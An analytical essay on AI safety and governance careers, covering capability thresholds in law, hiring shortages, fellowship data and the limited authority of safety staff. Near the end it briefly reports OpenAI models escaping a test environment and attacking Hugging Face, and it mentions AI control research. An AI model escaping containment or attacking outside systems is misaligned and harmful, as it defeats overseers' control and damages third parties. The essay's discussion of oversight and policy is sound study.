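# Why AI safety and policy talent is undervalued, and how to make careers that combine the two attractive

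## What combined technical and policy work is, and who employs people to do it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including research on making them behave as intended. AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI, and the work of making them. A combined role needs working knowledge of both machine learning and policymaking. For example, a civil servant who drafts a testing requirement for advanced AI has to know how model tests work and how much their results prove, as well as how a draft becomes law, who can challenge it and who will enforce it.

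Combined technical and policy work is easy to confuse with technical AI governance, which means technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, such as tests, audits and ways to verify compliance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) maps that field and separates it from AI safety by excluding work that directly makes a system safer. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking is AI safety, while a method that lets an outside auditor check the refusals without access to the model's inner workings is technical AI governance.

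The map has six headings: assessment, access, verification, security, ecosystem monitoring and operationalization, which means translating principles and legal requirements into concrete technical procedures or standards. A cryptographer can spend a career on verification without ever meeting a legislator, but operationalization is the hardest of the six to do without combining technical and policy work.

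### One legal threshold, worked through

Suppose a legislature wants to set extra requirements for any AI model with "dangerous cyber capability". To make that phrase enforceable, somebody has to choose a test, decide what result triggers the requirements and who runs the test, and word the rule so that it still works for future models.

A multiple-choice exam on computer security costs little to run, but it measures what a model knows, which can differ greatly from what it can do. A task in which the model uses software tools over many steps to find and exploit a flaw comes closer to measuring the potential harm. Dawn Song cites two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can now exploit vulnerabilities in real software. She is a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose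 models. The choice between tests also depends on the law's purpose, which an engineer cannot settle alone. If legislators fear amateurs who shut down hospitals, the tester should measure how much the model helps an amateur, but if they fear espionage by foreign states, the tester should measure what it adds to a skilled team.

The statute must also set the score at which its duties begin. Suppose a model succeeds at a given attack in one attempt out of ten. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 65% over ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 96% over thirty. So a statute that applies to any model that "can complete" the attack is very vague unless it specifies the number of attempts, and a sensible number depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make.

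Results from small tests are less reliable. If the duties begin at a 50% success rate and a model's true rate is 40%, the model will still reach the threshold on a 20-task test about one time in four. With 200 tasks, that happens less than one time in a hundred. A statistician can work out these error rates, but where to set the threshold should depend on a political judgement about whether it is worse to burden a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one.

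Someone must then run the test. The developer knows the model best but has a financial interest in the result. A government body can run the test if it has staff, computing power and access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, advertises "priority access to top models" to its recruits. A regulator would probably also want to test a version with the safeguards switched off, since someone who stole the model could try to remove them. Whether the regulator can compel a company to hand over that version is a legal question.

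The last problem is deciding which future models the rules should cover. The EU and California have both based this on the computing power used in training. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a model counts as having "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider can contest this by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

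Computing power appeals to people drafting laws because developers can count it without arguing about test design. But it is only a proxy for danger, and California's legislators knew this. The text of their act, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk later and may then need new legislation. That could happen soon, since the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

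A rule that takes all this into account might read as follows (the wording and the numbers are invented):

> A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must run the cyber test in the Schedule before release and after any major change. If the model completes at least a third of the tasks within ten attempts each, the duties in Part 2 apply. The Institute may repeat the test, and may order it for any other model it has reason to think would reach that score. The Institute must review the Schedule every six months. A developer may appeal against a result.

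Computing power here determines only who must take the test. The test is set out in a schedule that a technical body can change without a new act. The EU has a roughly similar layered arrangement. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary code fills in the detail. Below the code are company documents such as the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which defines tiers of capability for cyber offence and other risks and describes the mitigations for each tier.

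A draft law on AI can go wrong when its writers lack either legal or technical knowledge. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model "without meaningful human intervention". A lawyer may find that clear enough, but a tester will ask whether a person who picks the target and types one instruction has intervened meaningfully, because the answer decides how to set up the test. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that raise similar questions. One exempts risks from information that is already public in substantially the same form, so somebody has to judge what a model adds to a web search. Another limits certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which excludes near misses that engineers tend to learn from.

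An engineer working alone would make different mistakes, probably producing a good benchmark with no appeals process, no agency responsible for it and no majority to pass it. Politics matters too. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) recounts that the state legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. The veto does not prove that the bill's drafters lacked policy skill, but it meant that the thresholds they wrote never took effect.

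### The argument of 2024, and what has changed

In *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) make a full case that governments lack both the tools and the people for this kind of work. They compared the technical requirements in major AI policy texts from the EU, the US and China with what researchers could do at the time.

The EU and the US wanted developers to notify the government about very large models, but there was no way to verify whether someone was training one. All three jurisdictions required developers to assess risks, although many risks had no evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves). US agencies were to work on detecting AI-generated content, but detection was unreliable when the content had no watermark. The EU wanted training data free of bias, but there is no agreed definition of fairness.

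The second half of the paper is about people. Reuel and her co-authors describe three jobs for technical staff in government: to inform priorities, to turn priorities into verifiable requirements, and to enforce them. Their cautionary tale comes from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes, and the software escaped closer scrutiny because it had a low-risk classification. (The paper also mentions limited resources and industry pressure.)

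The evidence for an actual shortage was weaker. The paper's main figure, from a 2017 source, is that fewer than 1% of US graduates with a doctorate in AI went into government, while more than 65% went into the private sector. This does not show whether agencies had tried to hire such graduates or how many they needed, and the authors themselves say there was little empirical evidence on how prepared governments were.

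Parts of the 2024 picture have changed. President Trump revoked one of the US documents, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. In Europe, some of the people who had described the gap went to work on it. The title page of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Anka Reuel as a vice-chair, along with three of her co-authors on *Open Problems*: Yoshua Bengio as a chair, and Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, which is close to a definition of the combined role. Testing has also advanced. A government institute can now measure, however imperfectly, the lag between open and closed models on cyber tasks, which it puts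 at four to seven months.

Other parts of the 2024 paper still hold. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace progress across the whole frontier. This complaint is narrower than the 2024 paper's because it concerns tools for slowing automated AI research, not issues such as privacy or bias. But to enforce a slowdown, a government would need to know who was training what, and the 2024 paper listed that among the things nobody could verify.

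### Who employs people for this work

Government bodies hire technical people to do research and to support regulation. AISI is a research organisation inside a British ministry. It evaluates AI's risks to national security and public safety, works on safeguards, and briefs policymakers. It reports more than 100 technical staff, some of them senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The EU AI Office also has to regulate. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an early comparison, lists regulation as a function of the EU office, and research and development as a function of AISI and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An evaluator at AISI can publish a finding and leave the response to others, whereas a finding at the AI Office may have to support a legal decision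 that a company will contest.

The two European employers nonetheless want many of the same people, because their mandates overlap (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Looking Ahead*). When Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the AI Office had recruited 27 "technology specialists" but had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

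Frontier AI companies hire safety researchers, evaluators and policy staff. They most need people with both technical and policy knowledge to write documents that must satisfy engineers and regulators. Such documents include the safety frameworks and transparency reports that, Goodwin notes, SB 53 now requires the most advanced developers to publish. These roles compete for company leaders' attention with a growing share of sales jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs grew over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

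Non-profits and think tanks hire people who can turn a technical finding into a recommendation, track where AI is heading, or build and run tests that neither a company nor a government controls. Universities hire mainly for research and teaching, and much of their contribution to policy comes through part-time work such as advisory panels, standards committees and sabbaticals in government. *Open Problems* gives some idea of where such work happens. Most of its 33 authors listed a university or a non-profit as their affiliation, including Stanford, Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for Progress, and none listed a government body.

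### How many people do it

No good count of combined roles exists, and the available figures are loose counts of AI safety as a whole. In September 2025, a volunteer estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide, up from roughly 400 in 2022. About 600 were in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The volunteer listed organisations with the help of web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the relevant staff from each organisation's website. These estimates err in both directions. A researcher at one university centre said it had 18 technical staff, where the tally had 10, while a researcher at another, listed with 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The method also misses academics who do safety research without using the label, and probably many groups in China.

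*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, gives a second estimate for the companies. The companies would not give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count was broad and included temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams, which is a reasonable point but impossible to check from outside.

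The volunteer's tally had only about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 50 technical staff at AISI. Replacing those figures with Glass.ai's 373 and AISI's own 100 raises the total from 1,100 to about 1,400. Anything from 1,000 to 2,000 seems defensible. Combined roles are a fraction of that, perhaps a few hundred, though this is a guess. The wider AI labour market is far larger. CSET counted about 1.6 million job postings for AI development since 2010 in the United States alone.

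### Three meanings of "undervalued"

People who call this work undervalued can mean that it pays too little, that it carries too little prestige, or that those who do it have too little authority. A job can have one of these problems without the others. A safety researcher at a frontier company may have a high salary and the respect of colleagues but no say over whether a model goes on sale. An official at a regulator may earn much less but have the power to demand documents from that company.

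The claim that this work is underpaid means that it pays less than it is worth to society. Taken literally, this is true of most useful jobs, because customers or citizens keep part of the benefit. It becomes a problem when someone can choose between two jobs and the one worth more to society pays less, because people who choose by salary will leave the more valuable job unfilled. That value is hard to measure. If a threshold set by an official prevents a cyberattack, nobody sees the damage it avoided or pays for avoiding it. A low salary doesn't prove that the work is undervalued either, because some people willingly accept less for work they believe in.

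The claim is that combined work earns less prestige, or standing among peers, than comparable work. For a machine learning researcher, the obvious peers are other machine learning researchers. In a 2024 position paper, Reuel and colleagues warn that academics who take on governance work may progress more slowly towards tenure, but they present this as likely and do not measure it. The famous names on the EU's code are little evidence of whether combined work earns prestige, since Bengio, for example, was eminent long before he chaired a working group.

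Safety staff have authority when they can change a company's decisions. According to Olson's column in Mint, former employees had rarely seen a company hold a model back over safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he quit in February 2026, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. People who leave in protest are not a representative sample, and those who won their arguments have less reason to speak publicly. Headcounts don't show how much authority safety staff have, because two people who can stop a release have more than two hundred who can only advise. Better evidence would be a record of how often safety staff objected to a release and what the company then did.

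## How to tell whether there is a shortage, and of whom

Employers in AI safety and governance say that they struggle to fill posts, and this can be true even though many people who apply for those posts are rejected. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that the research fellowship received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 round and made 126 offers, or 5.7%. (A fellowship is a paid, time-limited programme that trains people or places them in a host organisation.) In an earlier round, yeedrag (2025) spent 22 hours on forms and tests for MATS alone and got no offer, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. Yet the EU AI Office's safety unit, which oversees the most capable models, had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article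 that draws on Politico.

### Why a post stays empty

Suppose a government institute advertises for someone who can design cyber tests and explain the results to ministers, and the post is still empty six months later. There are at least four possible reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Perhaps hardly anyone applied, which the institute can check from its own records. If it got a dozen applications when similar employers get hundreds, people haven't heard of the job, can't take it because of its location or citizenship rules, or don't want it at that salary. Better terms and more advertising might help, but another training course probably wouldn't.

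Another possibility is that 400 people applied and none could do the work. To show this, the institute would have to write down beforehand what the job requires, test applicants on it and keep the scores. If the best applicants all fail the same part of the test, for example because they can build an evaluation but don't know which committee handles a bill, the missing skill is fairly clear. Rejected CVs are much weaker evidence, since the institute may have turned away people who would have done well. It could check by tracking how some of them did elsewhere.

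An apparent talent shortage may also be a shortage of money. If a manager wants four testers but has the budget for one, people may call the difference a talent gap. Evidence of a budget problem would be a list of runners-up whom the interviewers wanted to hire but couldn't afford.

Finally, the institute may have money, approved posts and capable juniors on its shortlist, but still reject them because its two senior testers already spend half the week checking other people's work. It has run out of supervision capacity, the number of newcomers that experienced staff can train without their own work suffering. An employer in this position will turn down juniors who pass the test while its senior posts stay open for months, and training more juniors would only increase the number it turns down.

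In all four cases, managers will say in a survey that hiring is hard, so only studies that examine why are useful.

### What employers have told researchers

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from non-profits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. Their main complaint was limited capacity to supervise. A senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before quality drops, so organisations hire people who need little help, even when they have funding for more staff. At some larger organisations, staff could have supervised newcomers, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring any.

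Managers rely on recommendations from people they trust because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. Having worked with a candidate counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. On the technical side, senior researchers who can mentor others were the scarcest, and the hardest skill to teach was "research taste", a sense of which projects are worth doing.

In governance, by contrast, many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how a regulation gets made. The interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government. In reply to a reader, MATS added that employers want people with technical knowledge and organisational judgement who can carry an idea through government and explain it to non-experts. This is very close to the combined role, and it is one of the few published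 statements of demand for that role based on asking employers.

However, only a few of the interviews were about governance. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. It also trains the people these organisations hire, so it has an interest in the answer, although the finding that they cannot absorb more juniors is not flattering to a programme that trains juniors.

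80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 2025. The leaders said they had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). Barnes does not report how many leaders named each group.

The same respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty for an AI policy role. Several also said a short course or fellowship could give a talented person enough AI background for jobs outside technical research. If so, it should be easy to fix a shortage of people with both skills by finding people with two years on a legislative committee and teaching them about AI for a few months. Employers still report difficulty hiring, which suggests that few such people apply, or that employers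 demand more in practice than they do in surveys.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 synthesis of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, is the broadest source. It lists shortages of senior researchers, research managers, security specialists, senior operations staff and grantmakers. In policy, it lists shortages of experienced political operators and people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge.

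The support for that last claim is weak. The synthesis attributes it to "newer but unpublished data", and the most comprehensive public source it found on governance hiring dates from 2023. That source's author had been around AI safety for four months and was less certain about policy than about any other part of the field. The synthesis also draws heavily on material from MATS, so it doesn't independently confirm the interviews.

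A shortage of people with both skills is therefore plausible but poorly documented. Anyone planning to spend money on it would benefit from first checking who applied for their own last vacancy and why they rejected those applicants.

### What the fellowship figures can prove

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, and reports acceptance rates below 3% at many of them. It counts another 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy, and puts their output, as a guess, in the mid-hundreds of fellows a year. The acceptance rates come from the author's research, which was unpublished at the time.

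Acceptance rates overstate the competition because people apply to several programmes. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to five fellowships with 40 places each. Each fellowship accepts 4% of its applicants, but 200 people, or 20%, get in somewhere.

The MATS figures for 2026 are more informative because they show at which stage applicants dropped out. Mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Those 63 are good evidence of a surplus, since at least one mentor assessed each of them and thought them worth ranking. It is harder to tell how many of the other 2,000 or so could have done the work. MATS cut 1,187 of them after language models scored their materials against rubrics, and a low score doesn't prove that an applicant was incapable.

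Applicants interested in governance did somewhat worse. Of the applicants who reached the final stage, mentors ranked 15% of those who had chosen policy and strategy, 16% of those who had chosen technical governance, and 23% of those who had chosen empirical research. Governance mentors may have seen fewer people they wanted, or there may have been fewer governance mentors. The groups overlap because applicants could choose more than one track.

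*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships, and at least a few in governance, accept fewer people than they have room for. A lack of supervisors probably doesn't explain the empty places if the programmes had room for more people. More likely, either too few applicants were good enough or the selectors were too strict.

The best evidence against a surplus is that most fellows go on to work in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found that the average fellowship retained people in the field at about the same rate as MATS. The analysis covered only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn and relied on quick, subjective judgements of who counts as working in AI safety.

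Even if 80% is right for past cohorts, it seems unlikely to hold for this one. If 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows found work in the field, it would have to take on 1,600 to 2,000 people in about a year, when it now employs roughly 1,400. Either the field will more than double, or the rate will fall, or the count of fellows includes many who attend two programmes or go back to finish a degree. Each is probably true to some extent, but growth that fast seems the least likely.

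### A worked example of the supervision limit

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the supply of fellows. Suppose 200 senior people across the field can each supervise two newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs 18 months before they can work alone. That makes 200 × 2 = 400 supervised places. Each becomes free every 1.5 years, so 400 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 267 open up per year.

With 2,250 fellows finishing in a year (the middle of the estimate), there are about eight fellows for each place. If half of them want to do something else, there are still about four for each place. The table shows how this ratio depends on the assumptions.

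| Newcomers per supervisor | Months of supervision | Places opening per year | Fellows per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 267 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 400 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 533 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 800 | 3 |

In the base case, one more supervisor adds 1.3 places a year, while another hundred fellows add none. A funder who believes these numbers should therefore pay to recruit or free up senior staff, or to make newcomers independent sooner, before paying for another cohort.

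Two newcomers per supervisor is close to the ratio in fellowships. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or 1.7 fellows per mentor. But those mentors signed up for only ten weeks, and 115 people had applied to mentor, so short-term mentors are apparently not that scarce. Supervising an employee for a year and a half is a much bigger commitment, and a researcher who enjoys mentoring for a summer may well refuse it.

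The example also ignores growth in the number of supervisors. If a fifth of each year's 267 newcomers can supervise others after three years, they add about 53 supervisors and 71 places a year, though newcomers who start in 2026 won't add any until 2029. A newcomer to a combined role may need two teachers, one who knows how to test models and one who knows how the ministry works. Few organisations have both, so the limit is likely to be tighter for combined roles.

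A lack of supervisors could hold hiring back, but *AI safety undervalues founders* blames a lack of people who start organisations. It considers the objection that there are too few good ideas to employ more people, and replies that several research agendas could employ them. One is AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they try to misbehave. If the objection is right, extra supervisors would have little useful work to assign.

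A shortage of grantmakers can also keep available money from funding jobs. By one estimate in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and are so short of time that they leave promising opportunities unfunded. When an organisation cannot afford to hire, the cause may therefore be a shortage of grantmakers' time rather than of money.

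### Demand from new laws and promises

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and request access to them. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, in one set it asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations, and in another it asked more than 30 companies for details of their training data. Commission staff now have to read the replies, judge whether the evaluations in them were any good and decide what the law allows the Commission to do in response. If the replies are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation.

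The unit responsible for the most capable models is small. Stan reports 36 people, tportal 37, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* about 35. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that it had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, but these may be the people already in the unit, since the numbers are so close.

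Estimates of how many staff the EU needs are about four times higher. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Dagens PS says the work will probably require more than 150. Transformer reported that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the compliance and safety units together.

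Going from 40 people to 160 by 2030 means hiring about 30 a year, plus replacements for those who leave. That is a small number compared with the several hundred people who finish governance fellowships every year, but most of those fellows are junior. Some public posts are open only to citizens of certain countries, and Barnes's respondents found European citizens with AI knowledge very hard to hire. Dagens PS also blames slow recruitment on the EU's fixed pay scales.

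Posts can also be recommended without being funded. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to add 53 people to centralise enforcement and manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision. Even if all 53 had gone to the unit for the most capable models, it would have fewer than 100 people.

The Commission has worked around the gap in two ways. In January 2026 it chose Matthieu Delescluse to head the unit. He is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy, but tportal notes that he had no direct experience of AI safety. His appointment could be a compromise after a failed search for someone with experience in both policy and AI safety, or a sensible decision to put an experienced administrator in charge of technical staff. The Commission has also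 appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can advise on how to evaluate a model, but the unit still has to do the casework.

In the United States, people outside government will do much of the new work. Illinois will require audits from 2028, California is to have a registry of auditors, and some frontier AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. The number of people needed can be roughly estimated with invented figures. If ten developers each need a yearly audit by five people over three months, that takes 12.5 full-time auditors. If five companies each host four full-time evaluators, that adds 20. The total is about 33 people, and even three times as many would be only about 100.

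Auditors have to be people whose judgement both a company's engineers and a regulator will accept. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the EU unit's staff. Auditors will probably come from the same senior group that supervises newcomers. In the worked example, if 50 of the 200 supervisors left to become auditors or inspectors, the places for newcomers would fall from 267 a year to 200. New laws could therefore make it harder for juniors to enter the field, at least for a few years, unless audit firms train juniors themselves, as accountancy firms do.

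### Governments that have not counted

The US government doesn't know how many AI specialists it lacks. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026), agencies have long had trouble working out their own needs, and they tell Congress too little about their hiring problems and talent gaps. The Partnership wants each agency to list the AI skills it will need and the positions it will have to fill over the next two years. It also wants agencies to work out what they lost in 2025, when, for example, nearly every member of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service resigned.

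Without such an inventory, researchers count job listings. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 56,000 technical federal job listings since 2016, just under 3% of which mentioned AI. AI listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024. Since the start of 2025, agencies have posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

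That drop came during cuts across the whole federal workforce, when staff still on probation were the easiest to dismiss, so it almost certainly doesn't mean that agencies had hired all the AI specialists they wanted. Advertisements measure the demand that employers have agreed to fund, which can fall while the need grows. Many of these jobs involve using AI inside government, for instance to process benefits claims, so they are only a rough guide to the demand for people who can test or regulate it.

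### The case against calling it a shortage

A sceptic could accept most of this evidence and still argue that there is no shortage, and that the field has plenty of capable juniors whom employers are too fussy to hire.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with job performance. Staff who face thousands of applications can also spend very little time on each, so some good people will fail by chance. Trusted recommendations make hiring less risky for a manager who has no time to train anyone, but they also shut out people whom the manager's colleagues have never met.

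Employers may also be looking in too few places. The synthesis claims that almost no pools of candidates outside AI safety have experience in "fieldbuilding", which includes running fellowships and advising people on careers. When a reader challenged this, the author replied that such people exist but are very difficult to find. Another reader pointed out that the environmental, labour and health movements have employed organisers for decades. The objection seems even stronger for policy jobs, because governments employ many people who have written and enforced rules for medicines, aircraft or banks. They would have to learn about AI, but that need not take long if Barnes's respondents are right.

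Employers can answer that rejecting a capable junior makes sense if they lack the staff to supervise one. That defence does not apply to any programme with spare mentors and unfilled places. An employer could test whether its hiring bar is too high by taking a few randomly chosen applicants from just below it and comparing them after a year with hires from just above it.

AI may be reducing the demand for juniors. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They reasoned that AI agents can now implement whole features, and that senior engineers get more out of these tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept such code, and somebody has to rewrite it later. If so, juniors who use AI could need more supervision per person, even as employers need fewer of them.

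These are expectations rather than hiring records, and MATS told a reader who asked that it had not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up. At the time of the interviews, technical organisations still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. The interviewees also expected strategic judgement and people skills to become more important, which would favour combined roles over purely technical ones.

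But people usually develop that judgement in junior jobs. An organisation that stops hiring juniors because AI can do their work saves on supervision now, but in five years it will have to hire its senior staff from other organisations, which won't have them either if most have done the same.

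## Why the work is held in lower regard

Low regard could explain part of the hiring problem, since capable people tend to avoid jobs that their peers look down on. There seems to be no survey in which people rank combined roles against other jobs. The available evidence comes from interviews with company staff, data on research grants, a journalist's reporting and counts of who sits on government committees. Most of it covers only the technical or the policy half of the work, and how the work is regarded depends a lot on the employer.

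### Ethics staff in product companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on "responsible AI" at technology companies. These staff try to find and fix harms such as racial bias before a product reaches the public. Their colleagues were mostly friendly. Kate (the names are pseudonyms) said that everyone she approached wanted to help. Ethics staff ran into trouble when they asked a team to change something, because they had no authority to insist.

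Product launches usually took priority over ethics work. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious fix would have delayed the launch. Kate learned to tell teams that she was there to help them make a better product, and very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics".

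Metrics were another barrier, because companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness has no agreed metric. Engineers who received a toolkit for measuring fairness would ask what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often couldn't tell them. James, an intern at a company whose business depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by throttling activity on it, but he never saw any.

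Companies also reorganised so often that James had three bosses in a three-month internship. This disrupted everybody's work but probably hurt ethics staff more than most, since they got things done through personal relationships and had to build new ones each time.

All this made it risky to object. Promotions depended on the metrics, so anyone who held up a launch could damage their colleagues' careers as well as their own. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected that one day he would find a problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

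Interviews can't show how common such experiences are. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. They also didn't compare the interviewees with, say, security or accessibility staff, who may have the same complaints. Two figures in the paper come closer to measuring the problem. It cites a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether they knew of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. That sample is tiny, and managers who haven't heard of a team don't necessarily look down on it.

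*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), which draws on 2023 interviews with 26 people at eight companies, gives similar examples of how little authority ethics staff had. One company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures brought in an applied scientist three months before a major launch and told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist also described product teams that gave ethics staff no proper access to the product, so the only effective way to audit it was to write scripts that scraped data from it. Another participant's company laid off a senior ethics employee, then informally asked the participant to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

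Not everyone resented this. Several participants thought their job was to supply accurate information, and the applied scientist, though frustrated, said product managers should make the final decision.

The most effective way to change a product was to cite the law. One participant said that if a single lawyer says a regulation requires something, executives' objections no longer matter. Few such requirements existed for AI in 2023. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now impose some on frontier AI companies, so a person who can connect a test result to a legal duty should have more influence there than these interviewees had. This is an inference, and checking it would require repeating the interviews.

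### Safety teams at frontier AI companies

Both interview studies mainly concern fairness and harmful content in ordinary products. Safety researchers at frontier AI companies are in a different position because some of them run tests that their employers have publicly promised to act on. Recent evidence about these researchers' standing comes mostly from news reports about OpenAI and xAI.

OpenAI has broken up several teams of this kind. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) reports that in May 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that it later disbanded a seven-person team that promoted its mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. The seven moved to other teams, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief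 futurist". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Achiam had left by August 2026, as had OpenAI's ethics chief and one of its safety leaders.

In the latest case, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both accounts describe the same new arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams handle separate subjects such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The reported change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI is unlikely to have thought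 the work unnecessary.

An organisation chart is poor evidence of safety staff's standing. Putting them inside existing teams could bring them into decisions earlier, which many of Ali's interviewees wanted, but it could also mean, as Constantin argues, that no single team sees the whole picture. Their standing depends most on whether they can still delay a release.

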